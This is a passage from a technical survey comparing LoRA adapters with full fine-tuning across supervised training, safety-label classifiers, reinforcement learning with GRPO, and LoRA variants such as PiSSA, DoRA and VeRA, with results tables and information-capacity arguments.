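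Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on new knowledge by training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. Training on the documents alone raised the model's score on questions about them from 18% to 43% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions. Even training Qwen3-32B on its own answers, which contain nothing new to it, made it worse at following instructions. Supervised training can evidently cause forgetting even when the adapter has enough capacity.

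LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning, but a model trained with a small adapter can still lose earlier abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found a substantial loss with ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes to the adapter weights that matter most for earlier abilities recovered about 4 points, but stronger penalties made the model learn less of the new task or learn it more slowly.

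### Safety labels and the form of the answer

A task can also be so small that capacity should hardly matter. In October 2026, Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifying whether a user's prompt is safe. They used an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and a decoder, which generates text from left to right. Each model had 400 million parameters, and both were pretrained on the same data. The training set had 29,095 labelled prompts. Rank-16 adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices had 8.1 million trainable parameters, about a fiftieth as many as full fine-tuning.

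The researchers repeated most settings with 15 random seeds. They decided in advance to call the two methods equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lay within 2 points either way. The scores are averages of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe prompts, in percent:

| Model and training target | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, label from a new output layer | 82.6 | 84.6 |
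| The same with tuned learning rates | 84.4 | 84.1 |
| Decoder, label from a new output layer | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Decoder, label as a generated word | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Decoder, generated label followed by a reason | 82.7 | 82.6 |

At the preset learning rates, LoRA scored 2 to 3 points below full fine-tuning whenever the target was the label alone. The preset rate for LoRA was ten times that for full fine-tuning, in line with earlier findings. A search on the encoder found that the best rate for both methods was a quarter of the preset one, so the ratio of ten was right. But the preset rates lowered LoRA's validation score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2. A comparison that follows the tenfold rule is therefore still unfair to LoRA if the rate for full fine-tuning is too high.

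When Alderete and colleagues added a one-sentence reason after the label, LoRA improved by 4.0 points and full fine-tuning by 1.3, which closed the gap between them. They had expected longer targets to be harder for a low-rank update. The model writes the label before the reason, so the reason can't influence the label at test time and can only help by changing what the model learns in training.

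Extra length alone did not help LoRA. With the same fixed sentence after every label, LoRA scored 78.2%, slightly below its result with the label alone. With reasons written for other prompts that had the same label, it kept 60% of the gain. The model learned the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps and then got almost no training signal from it, while varied reasons continued to provide one. The researchers suggest that a low-rank update may depend more on a continuing signal, but they have not tested this under full fine-tuning. Some of the gain may also come from the poor learning rate. Halving it improved the label-only decoder by 1.7 points, but the researchers did not retrain the version with reasons at the lower rate.

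These classifiers scored well on their tests but were unreliable on other data. The trained models wrongly flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that look harmful, while an 8-billion-parameter model given only instructions flagged 2% to 3%. Adding reasons lowered the rate from 66% to 29% for the LoRA decoder and from 46% to 34% for the fully fine-tuned one, though results varied widely between seeds. Choosing between LoRA and full fine-tuning mattered less here than choosing between a small trained model and a large one with instructions.

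### What makes a task hard for an adapter

A rough comparison of the information in the training data with the adapter's capacity explains some of these results. The table assumes 1 bit per token of text, 1 bit per safety label and a capacity of 2 bits per adapter parameter.

| Training data | Bits in the data | Adapter | Room in bits | Against full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python documents | 20 billion | Rank 256 | 1.3 billion | Behind |
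| Programming questions | 73 million | Rank 16 | 80 million | Far behind |
| Programming questions | 73 million | Rank 64 | 320 million | Behind |
| Programming questions | 73 million | Rank 256 | 1.3 billion | Level |
| Maths questions | 103 million | Rank 64 | 320 million | Nearly level |
| Safety labels | 29,000 | Rank 16 | 16 million | Level after tuning |

The adapters most likely fell short on the Python documents because of the amount of new information, as the documents contain about 15 times as many bits as the largest adapter could store. That doesn't explain why rank 64 was too low for the programming questions, where the adapter had four times the capacity it needed by this count. The same adapter was almost enough for the maths questions, even though they have more tokens.

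Distance from the pretraining data could explain that difference, as Biderman and colleagues propose, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the amount of information in each dataset. Unfamiliar text takes more bits per token to encode, and repetitive text takes fewer. The loss during the first pass through each dataset would show how much information the code and the maths contained. If the code contained no more than the maths, its difficulty must come from the kind of change it requires or from how the adapters trained.

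A small adapter can fall further behind full fine-tuning during a long run on fresh data, as in the continued-pretraining results. On a fixed dataset, LoRA often needs more passes than full fine-tuning to reach its best score. On Tülu-v2-mix, full fine-tuning did best after two passes and LoRA after four. On the maths questions, full fine-tuning scored 64.1% after two passes, and the rank-256 adapter peaked at 63.4% after eight. Stopping both methods after the same few passes can therefore make slow training look like a lack of capacity.

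Each LoRA pass takes less computation than a pass of full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab calculates that full fine-tuning needs 3N² multiplications per token for an N × N matrix, while LoRA at rank r needs 2N² + 6Nr. At N = 4096 and r = 32, LoRA needs 68% as many, so running twice as many passes with LoRA takes about a third more computation than full fine-tuning. The smaller computation per pass may not save time, because Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA tended to run more slowly than full fine-tuning on standard software.

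The number of training examples is a poor guide to the rank a task needs. Rank 16 was enough for conversation with 326,000 mixed examples, but not for code with 110,000 programming questions. The high rank of full fine-tuning's updates doesn't establish the rank a task needs either, partly because Biderman and colleagues measured it only in continued pretraining.

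## Why reinforcement learning needs little rank, and where that fails

A rank-16 adapter was too small for 110,000 programming questions when it was trained to imitate written answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself and learns only from how well each one scored. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this leaves so little to store that a rank-1 adapter should be enough, and its experiments support this. In other experiments, adapters have failed under reinforcement learning, sometimes because the rank was too high, but a lack of capacity explains none of these failures well.

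### How much one reward can reveal

Imagine that the reward function R is one of many possible rules for scoring answers, and that training has to discover which. In each episode, the model samples an answer y to a prompt x and receives a single reward at the end. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, then change the weights along

g = s · Adv, where s = ∇ log P(y | x).

The vector s is the direction in which the weights must move to make y more probable. The advantage Adv is the reward minus a baseline, such as the group's mean, and it determines how far the weights move along s and whether they move forwards or backwards. Thinking Machines Lab limits the information in g as follows, treating everything that happened earlier in training as known:

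1. The model produces y and s without using R, so s contains no information about R.
2. Anyone who has s and Adv can compute g, and a computation cannot create information. So g contains no more information about R than s and Adv do together.
3. Since s contributes nothing by itself, this information is at most the entropy of Adv, the average number of bits needed to record its value.
4. If Adv can take K different values, its entropy is at most log₂ K.

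In symbols, with I for shared information and H for entropy:

I(g; R) ≤ I(s, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | s) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ K

A right-or-wrong reward therefore provides at most 1 bit of information, and a score from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits, however long the answer is. Subtracting the group's mean lets Adv take more than two values, but the advantages in a group of eight answers depend only on eight right-or-wrong rewards, so the group still provides at most 8 bits.

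A binary reward provides a full bit of information only when success and failure are equally likely. Its entropy is 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 90% of the time, 0.08 bits if it succeeds 1% of the time, and zero if it never succeeds.

Thinking Machines Lab applies this to its own training run on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 sampled answers each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of reward bits, and could store 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. SFT on 10,000 solutions of 500 tokens each would supply about 5 million bits. The lab also counts 5.3 million episodes in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, and predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results.

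They present one bit per episode as an upper limit that may apply only to policy-gradient methods. A method that also trains the model to predict its environment could learn much more from each episode. How much a run actually learns also depends on the starting model.

The limit also covers only information about the reward function. The direction s depends on every word of the sampled answer, so training can also store details of answers the model happened to write. An adapter can fail for reasons other than limited storage, so only experiments can show whether rank 1 is enough.

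### Rank 1 and below

Thinking Machines Lab ran these experiments on MATH and GSM8K with the Llama-3.1-8B base model, using an algorithm similar to GRPO and sweeping the learning rate. It avoided Qwen models there because their pretraining included data that improves their math, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, to within the noise of such runs. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates.

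The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set of problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. With the best learning rate for each setting, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning progressed almost identically. Their results were also similar on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which were not in the training data. With both methods, the model began to write longer answers, check its work and try another approach when one failed.

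*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) makes the same one-bit argument and trains far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter, which has 8,192 on a single 4096 × 4096 matrix. The 13 trained numbers therefore have to control many weights at once, as in the intrinsic-dimension experiments. In a 16-bit format, they hold at most 208 bits, which is far too few to describe how to solve mathematics problems. Most of the ability must already be in the pretrained model, and training can only bring it out.

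### Few changed weights, but a high rank

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, but that the updates have nearly full rank. This seems at first to rule out rank-1 adapters.

An update can easily be both sparse and high-rank. The 4096 × 4096 identity matrix has non-zero entries in only 0.02% of its positions, and its rank is 4096. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to the rank, and a low-rank adapter may be unable to copy a sparse update. But as in supervised training, a different, low-rank update may work just as well.

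Rounding could also raise the measured rank. Neighbouring numbers in the 16-bit format bf16 differ by 0.4 to 0.8% of their size, so a stored weight stays the same if the change is much smaller than that. Here is a rank-1 change before and after such rounding, assuming that the weights in the top right and bottom left corners are too large for a change of 2 to register:

```
 intended change      stored change

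   4   2                4   0
   2   1                0   1
```

The stored change has fewer non-zero entries, but its rank is 2. If something similar happens in full fine-tuning, part of the high rank comes from the number format rather than the task. Comparing updates from runs that store the weights at higher precision would show how large this effect is.

### What SFT stores and GRPO does not

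Tan and colleagues measured how much SFT and GRPO store about their training examples. With each method, they trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for three passes over 2,000 prompts. GRPO sampled eight answers per prompt and gave each a reward of 1 if it began with the correct target. On three-digit addition, SFT raised accuracy from 77% to between 93.5% and 96%, and GRPO raised it to 94%.

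The researchers calculated how many bits training had removed from the code length of the training answers, and subtracted the same figure for 2,000 unseen additions. Learning to add shortens the code for both sets, whereas memorisation shortens it only for the first. One set might still be slightly easier than the other, so they repeated the measurement with control adapters trained on different additions and subtracted that result too:

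| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extra bits saved on training answers | 215 | 113 |
| The same for control adapters | 22 | 55 |
| Specific to the training examples | about 193 | about 57 |

The three-to-one ratio is rough, because each method had only three runs and the SFT controls varied by 36 bits. Both totals are far below the millions of bits that an adapter with 2.2 million parameters could hold.

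GRPO's figure is above zero because the starting model already gave the right answer in most of its samples. Each time GRPO rewards a correct sample, it raises the probability of that whole answer, so repeated rewards can store it. This is consistent with the one-bit limit, because GRPO sampled 48,000 answers over three passes, and their rewards could have provided far more than 57 bits.

A second experiment used answers the model would rarely produce. The model had to read a field from a personnel record in the prompt, but some training prompts asked for a secret code that appeared only in the target answer. SFT stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO stored none, although both methods reached 100% accuracy on the ordinary questions.

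For a two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the data, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, and at most 10 matched. The average code length of the secrets fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still above the 6.6 bits for a uniform guess among two-digit numbers. GRPO never sampled a correct eight-digit secret, so it had no correct answer to reinforce, and a larger adapter would not have helped. GRPO is therefore a poor way to teach arbitrary facts, though it is less likely than SFT to leave private facts in the adapter.

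### Rewards for every step or token

If the number of bits per episode determines the necessary rank, a reward for every token should require a larger adapter than a single final reward. A Stanford student tested this in a 2026 course project. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with GRPO and three kinds of reward. One rewarded only a correct final answer. Another scored each reasoning step with a model that judges whether the step looks plausible. The densest came from on-policy distillation, with the larger Qwen3-8B scoring every token. These are the accuracies in percent on 100 held-out problems, averaged over three runs:

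| | Final answer | Each step (peak) | Each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 42.7 |
| Rank 4 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| Rank 16 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| Rank 64 | 53.7 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| Rank 256 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 |

The untrained model scored 37.5%. With only 100 test problems, sampling error is about 5 points, and no column shows a clear trend with rank. Gernitis concludes that denser rewards do not require a higher rank and that the prediction based on bits is false.

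The runs were too short to support the second conclusion. Each had 100 steps, with 16 answers per step and at most 1,536 tokens per answer. Even if the densest reward supplied one bit per token, the total would be less than 2.5 million bits per run. In the random-token experiments of Tan and colleagues, a rank-1 adapter on a model of similar size, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stored about 2.3 million bits. The storage argument therefore also implies that rank 1 would be enough here, or very nearly so. A fair test would need a run long enough to fill the smaller adapters.

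Training with a reward for each step eventually failed at every rank and with full fine-tuning. Writing more steps earned more reward, so the answers grew until they hit the length limit without giving a final result, and accuracy fell to zero. Gernitis attributes this to the reward's design, which added up the scores of all the steps. Adding them up also made some updates about nine times as strong as normal.

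Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, a paper in the ICML 2026 proceedings, train a model with feedback on every token that comes from the model itself. The model attempts a problem, receives the outcome and writes a few notes on what went wrong. It then makes a new attempt without the notes. A copy of the model that has the notes in its prompt scores each token of this attempt, and training makes the tokens that the copy prefers more probable. The table shows accuracy in percent on AIME 2024 and on 500 MATH problems:

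| | 8B model, AIME | 8B model, MATH | 32B model, AIME | 32B model, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 64 | 70.0 | 79.4 | 78.3 | 85.1 |
| Rank 128 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.3 | 81.2 | 82.0 | 87.3 |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, rank 128 reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's AIME score. The starting model scored 45.0%, so the adapter achieved 94% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Another table in the paper gives 60.0% for the model after SFT, which would lower that share to 88%. The gap of 1.6 points is half a problem out of 30 and about as large as the variation between runs. But full fine-tuning came first and rank 64 last in all four columns, so a small benefit from more trainable weights is plausible.

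Liu and colleagues say that their method provides a number of bits proportional to the length of the answer. But by the argument above, the notes cannot contain more information about the reward function than the outcome they are based on. If the outcome is only "right" or "wrong", that is one bit per attempt, even if the copy then scores thousands of tokens. The token scores may speed up learning without giving the adapter much more to store. The remaining gap is therefore probably not caused by a shortage of storage, and it could also come from a learning rate better suited to full fine-tuning. The adapter sizes are also uncertain, because the paper lists 104 million parameters at rank 128, but an adapter of that rank on all of this model's matrices would have about 350 million.

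### When a higher rank makes training fail

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) report the clearest failure, which happened at high ranks. They trained the Qwen3-8B base model with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems, without prior SFT. Each run made one pass through the problems, with eight answers per problem, a batch size of 64 answers and α = 32. All ranks used the same learning rate.

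| Rank | Trained parameters | Effective rank of the update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 million | 1.0 | 79.3 |
| 4 | 10.9 million | 2.9 | 79.3 |
| 8 | 22 million | 4.7 | 78.1 |
| 16 | 43.6 million | 7.1 | 76.2 |
| 32 | 87.2 million | 10.2 | 77.3 |
| 64 | 174 million | 13.8 | 73.1 |
| 128 | 348 million | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| 256 | 696 million | 18.0 | 2.3 |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed and averaged 73.2% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 7.6. The results up to rank 64 are therefore consistent with those of full fine-tuning, and rank 1 was again sufficient.

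The collapse at rank 128 must be a failure of training, because a higher-rank adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, including the one that scored 79.3%. The adapters also had enough storage capacity. The reward combined correctness with six yes-or-no checks of the answer's format, so it provided at most 7 bits per answer, or about 300,000 bits over 43,192 answers. Even the rank-1 adapter could store several million bits.

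Kazakov and Javat tested whether noisy updates were the cause. Larger batches average over more answers, but they lowered accuracy. At a batch size of 256, accuracy at rank 64 fell to 6.0%, and a second seed gave a similar result. Larger batches mean fewer steps in a single pass, 168 instead of 674. This can explain why rank 8 reached only 20.3%, since it was still improving when the run ended, but the adapters of rank 64 and above never began to improve. Sampling 16 answers per problem raised accuracy at rank 256 only to 6.6%.

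The effective rank in the table measures how evenly an update is spread over its directions. It is the exponential of the entropy (in nats) of each direction's share of the update's squared size. Singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 1 give an effective rank of about 1.5, while four equal values give 4. *Structure Over Scale* says in its abstract on the ICML website that high-rank adapters fail because they let the optimiser satisfy the reward with degenerate solutions. The later full text is more cautious, because the failed rank-256 adapter had a higher effective rank than the successful rank-64 one.

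A model could still learn only the format, because a wrong answer in the right format could earn 0.75 points and correctness added only 1 point. Separate reward curves for format and correctness would show whether this happened.

Thinking Machines Lab trained the same base model on DeepMath without such a collapse, even at rank 128, according to Kazakov and Javat. It chose the best learning rate for each rank, and Kazakov and Javat acknowledge that this tuning could change where the collapse occurs. The factor α/r keeps only the first steps similar across ranks, so a learning rate that suits rank 8 may still be wrong for rank 128 later in training. Kazakov and Javat's setup was also fragile in other ways. With a constant learning rate, an adapter of a different design improved on MATH for about 200 steps, then lost nearly all its reward by step 280. Their results are good evidence that raising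 the rank without retuning can ruin a run, but weaker evidence that high-rank LoRA is unsuitable for GRPO. Two alternative adapter designs avoided the collapse in the same experiments.

In one small study, rank-8 adapters consistently failed to learn to reason. Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on a single graphics processor for less than 24 hours in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, a student research workshop paper. They attribute the failure to adapter capacity combined with the choice of starting model. However, a run that short produces few rewards, so the adapters are unlikely to have run out of capacity. Adapters that were only learning slowly would show the same failure after one day.

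The starting model made a larger difference than rank in the experiments of Kazakov and Javat. On the same hard problems, the best LoRA runs reached only 2.7% with Llama-3.1-8B and 2.3% with Apertus 8B, another base model. They suggest that the amount of pretraining matters, since Qwen3-8B was trained on more than twice as many tokens as either of the others. Under the bits argument, a more immediate obstacle is that a group with no correct answers contains no information about how to be right. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all eight sampled answers are wrong in 85% of groups. Easier problems or some SFT beforehand would be more likely to help such a model than a higher rank.

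## What alternative adapter designs change

Researchers have proposed many changes to LoRA to try to close its gap with full fine-tuning. He and colleagues implement more than 50 variants in a single codebase. Some variants raise the rank of the update without adding parameters, and some change the initialization or training dynamics. Others divide the rank unevenly among layers or shrink the adapter further.

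### More rank from the same number of parameters

A plain rank-8 adapter on a 4096 × 4096 matrix has 65,536 trainable parameters. Other designs use about as many parameters but arrange them so that the update can have a higher rank. The table uses ∘ for entry-by-entry matrix multiplication and omits constant scaling factors.

| Design | Update ΔW | Trained numbers | Maximum rank |
|---|---|---|---|
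| LoRA | BA | 65,536 | 8 |
| MELoRA | eight rank-8 adapters, each linking 512 inputs to 512 outputs | 65,536 | 64 |
| MoRA | DMC, where M is 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 256 |
| HiRA | W ∘ BA | 65,536 | 4,096 |
| RandLoRA | sum of 16 terms ΓᵢBᵢΛᵢAᵢ | 69,632 | 4,096 |

In MoRA, a fixed operation C compresses the input into 256 numbers, and a fixed operation D expands the result. In RandLoRA, B and A are frozen random matrices of rank 256, and training adjusts only the scaling factors on the diagonals of Γ and Λ.

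A rank-1 HiRA update to a 2 × 2 matrix shows where the extra rank comes from:

```
    W           BA (rank 1)       W ∘ BA (rank 2)

  1   2           3   1               3   2
  3   4           6   2              18   8
```

A rank-1 BA multiplies each row of W by one number and each column by another, which preserves W's rank as long as none of those numbers is zero. But whatever values B and A take, the product of the result's two diagonal entries is 2/3 of the product of the other two (here 24 and 36). HiRA at rank 1 therefore cannot produce a matrix of four ones, although a plain rank-1 adapter can.

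Raising an adapter's maximum rank without adding parameters does not raise the limit on how much information it can store. In a 16-bit format, 65,536 parameters can hold at most about a million bits, whatever formula turns them into an update. LoRA stores only 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter in practice, so another design might store more, but its maximum rank does not show whether it does.

Designs with fixed directions also cannot learn which directions to update, as LoRA can. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, a trained 256 × 256 core between two fixed matrices, each selecting 256 directions unrelated to the task, can reproduce on average (256/4096)², or 0.4%, of the squared Frobenius norm of the update a task calls for. If that update has 256 equal singular values, a plain rank-8 adapter can reproduce 8/256, or 3%. The core would do better than the rank-8 adapter only if the update had more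 than 2,048 equal singular values.

ReLoRA does add storage, by training adapters one after another. It trains a plain adapter, adds it to W and starts again with a new one. After N rounds, the update is

ΔW = (α/r)(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_N A_N),

with a rank of up to N × r. Eight rounds at rank 8 can reach rank 64 while training only 65,536 numbers at a time. The finished update contains eight times as many, and He and colleagues point out that the operator has to save the changed weights themselves instead of a small adapter file. Nothing guarantees that later rounds will use new directions.

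Low rank is also unlikely to be the usual problem. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning*, compared full fine-tuning with plain LoRA at ranks 8 to 128, tuning both methods on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. On learning altered facts, full fine-tuning led by at least 4 points at every rank. But raising the rank from 8 to 128 changed LoRA's score by −5.4, +2.4 and +0.3 points on the three models, so insufficient rank probably doesn't explain the gap. On medical questions, higher ranks did help, and rank 128 beat full fine-tuning on all three models. Rank hardly mattered for writing database queries. Tang and colleagues advise designers not to aim simply for the highest effective rank.

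### Where training starts and how it moves

PiSSA starts the adapter from the r strongest singular components of W and freezes the remainder:

W′ = (W − B₀A₀) + BA

When training starts, BA equals B₀A₀, so the model is unchanged. The total change is BA − B₀A₀, so its rank can reach 2r with the same number of trained parameters as LoRA. MiLoRA uses the same method with the r weakest singular components, to disturb the pretrained model less.

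LoRA-GA chooses the starting matrices from G, the gradient for the full matrix on a sample of training data. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, the first step changes the weights in proportion to

−(GAᵀA + BBᵀG).

LoRA-GA initializes A with the first r right singular vectors of the gradient G and B with the next r left singular vectors. GAᵀA then equals the first r terms of G's singular value decomposition, and BBᵀG equals the next r. Their sum is the best rank-2r approximation of the full fine-tuning step. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero, so only GAᵀA contributes, and A's directions are random. LoRA-GA's approximation holds only for the first step, after which both the gradient and the adapter change.

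LoRA+ keeps the usual starting values and gives B a learning rate 16 times that of A. Like rank-stabilised scaling, it leaves the maximum rank at r.

DoRA separates the length of each column of the weight matrix from its direction. It adds BA to W and then rescales each column to a trained length, so

W′ = (W + BA)S,

where S is a diagonal matrix of scaling factors. The change from the pretrained matrix is BAS + W(S − I), where I is the identity matrix. The term W(S − I) can have full rank, although DoRA trains only one extra number per column.

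### Uneven rank and smaller adapters

Plain LoRA gives every layer the same rank, although some layers may need more than others. AdaLoRA starts with a higher rank than it will keep, for example 1.5 times the final average, and removes the least useful directions during training. It writes the update as PΛQ, where Λ is diagonal. A penalty keeps the columns of P and the rows of Q close to perpendicular, so that the entries of Λ behave like singular values. The importance score is based on |w × g| for each trained parameter w with gradient g, which roughly estimates how much the loss would change if w were set to zero. AdaLoRA compares scores across the whole model and sets the lowest-scoring entries of Λ to zero, so layers can end up with different ranks, but none can exceed its starting rank.

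More recent methods use gradients to set the ranks before the main training. GoRA gives more rank to sensitive layers, where small changes to the weights affect the loss most. He and Fan (2026), in *LoRA-GA²*, argue that this wastes rank on a sensitive layer whose gradient has only one strong direction. They run 64 trial steps, average the gradients and restore the original weights. Each layer then gets a score of

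sensitivity × (effective rank of the gradient)^λ,

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take two layers of equal shape, an average rank of 8 and λ = 1. A layer with sensitivity 0.8 and effective rank 0.2 scores 0.16, and a layer with 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.45. After rounding down, they get ranks of 4 and 11. The less sensitive layer gets more because its gradient has more directions.

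VeRA saves parameters by using the same frozen random matrices B and A in every layer. The update is Λ_b B Λ_d A, and training adjusts only the diagonal entries of Λ_b and Λ_d, which total r + d_out numbers. The update's maximum rank is r, which can be large because the random matrices need no training. On a 4096 × 4096 matrix, VeRA at rank 256 trains 4,352 numbers, about half as many as plain LoRA at rank 1.

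LoRA-XS trains only an r × r matrix R in the update BRA, and takes B and A from the strongest singular components of the pretrained weight matrix W. At rank 16, R has 256 parameters, whatever the size of W. LoRA-SB has the same form but takes its directions from the gradient. Both methods choose directions that are more likely to matter than random ones, which is important because B and A stay fixed during training.

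### Variants with a tuned learning rate

Papers that introduce a new design usually report that it beats plain LoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, cite published gains of about 10% on GSM8K for PiSSA and 37.2% on commonsense reasoning for DoRA. Of the 64 such papers they examined, 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate, and only one tuned the learning rate and batch size and also compared several ranks.

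They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, tuning the learning rate for each. These are accuracies in percent on maths problems for Gemma-3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, at rank 128 and a batch size of 64, averaged over three runs:

| Learning rate | LoRA | DoRA | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000063 | 13.2 | 13.5 | 15.5 | 18.1 |
| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.00063 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
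| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 17.9 | 15.5 |
| Best of all rates tested | 20.5 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 20.7 |

PiSSA leads LoRA by 5 points at the lowest rate in the table and trails it by 4 at the highest. When each method uses its best rate, they differ by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison at ranks from 4 to 256 with the four methods in the table and a fifth that starts both A and B at random values. The largest gap between any two methods was 1.67 points on maths, at rank 32, and 2.15 points on code, at rank 4. PiSSA was worse than plain LoRA at ranks up to 32 and slightly better at 128 and 256. DoRA's advantage was largest at rank 8, about 1 point on both tasks. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best and worst of all ten methods were 0.84 points apart. On Llama-2-13B, no variant beat plain LoRA by more than 0.61 points.

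The best learning rates differ because the loss surface is more sharply curved at some starting points than at others. For a loss with curvature λ in one direction, a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. Training diverges once ηλ exceeds 2, so ten times the curvature requires about a tenth of the learning rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, the curvature at PiSSA's starting point was about ten times that of plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate was a tenth of LoRA's. For LoRA-GA, the curvature was up to a hundred times higher than for plain LoRA, and the best rate was about 18 times lower.

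An independent study by He and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after comparing 20 LoRA variants in more than 3,000 experiments on language and image tasks. With good settings, plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants, and the learning rate mattered more than any other setting. According to Lee and colleagues, that study used language models of only one size, with a fixed rank and training length, so the two comparisons complement each other.

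Some designs may still offer a real advantage. Lee and colleagues did not test AdaLoRA, MoRA, HiRA or ReLoRA, and their largest model had 13 billion parameters. They mention a gradient-based design, LoRA-One, whose developers swept the learning rate and still reported a gain of about 2%. Lee and colleagues also measured only accuracy on the new task, but a design such as MiLoRA might preserve more of the model's earlier abilities.

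The gains reported for LoRA-GA² may also depend on the learning rate. He and Fan report leads of 1.03 points on GSM8K and 0.87 on HumanEval over the best competing method, but they trained every method at a learning rate of 0.00005. In the Gemma runs on the same maths dataset, plain LoRA reached less than two-thirds of its best accuracy at rates that low. The best rate may differ for the 8-billion-parameter model He and Fan used.

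### Larger differences under reinforcement learning

One broad comparison, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), did find large differences between designs. The researchers used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with a variant of GRPO, to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 17,400 maths problems. Adapters that have a rank were set to rank 32, and every method used a learning rate of 0.00001.

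The table shows the paper's reported averages over six maths tests. These differ from the means of the paper's six listed scores, so the last column shows those means. MiSS expands one small trained matrix to the size of the full weight matrix, and IA³ only rescales some of the model's internal signals.

| Method | Reported average (%) | Mean of the six scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.5 | 36.6 |
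| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 | 38.8 |
| LoRA | 42.5 | 36.6 |
| DoRA | 46.6 | 40.6 |
| AdaLoRA | 44.2 | 38.1 |
| LoRA+ | 43.9 | 38.0 |
| MiSS | 43.4 | 37.4 |
| VeRA | 40.7 | 34.9 |
| IA³ | 22.3 | 16.4 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 | 13.3 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The lay summary of *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* on the ICML website recommends that researchers stop defaulting to LoRA. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. Plain LoRA did not improve on the starting model by the mean of the six scores, so it may have been poorly tuned. Yin and colleagues tried lower learning rates for LoRA but no higher ones. Reducing the rank from 32 to 16 raised its reported average from 42.5% to 43.9%, about level with AdaLoRA, LoRA+ and MiSS.

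DoRA's 4-point lead is harder to dismiss, but it almost disappeared on a 7-billion-parameter model, where DoRA scored 55.0%, plain LoRA 54.8%, LoRA+ 55.5% and MiSS 53.4%.

Yin and colleagues attribute PiSSA's collapse to its starting directions. They cite evidence that reinforcement learning mostly changes weights outside the strongest singular directions of W, which are the ones PiSSA trains. By this account, MiLoRA should have done well because it starts in the weakest directions, but its reward rose at first and then fell. Its final update was concentrated in the strongest directions. Yin and colleagues argue that MiLoRA's starting matrices are so close to zero that the gradient soon pulls the adapter there. This does not explain why plain LoRA, which also starts with BA at zero, did not collapse.

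The learning rate could explain PiSSA's failure just as well. In the supervised experiments of Lee and colleagues, PiSSA needed about a tenth of LoRA's learning rate, but here both used the same rate. Training PiSSA at a tenth of that rate would test this explanation. It is less convincing for MiLoRA, whose best supervised rate was closer to LoRA's, at about a third.

Yin and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trainable parameters. VeRA hardly improved on the starting model's reported average, and a rank-1 LoRA adapter did not improve on it at all. Slow training could also explain these results. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a parameter can move by only about 0.01 over 1,024 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. One of VeRA's two trained vectors starts at zero, so VeRA's update may have stayed too small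 to have much effect. Thinking Machines Lab tried a range of learning rates and found that rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on similar tasks.

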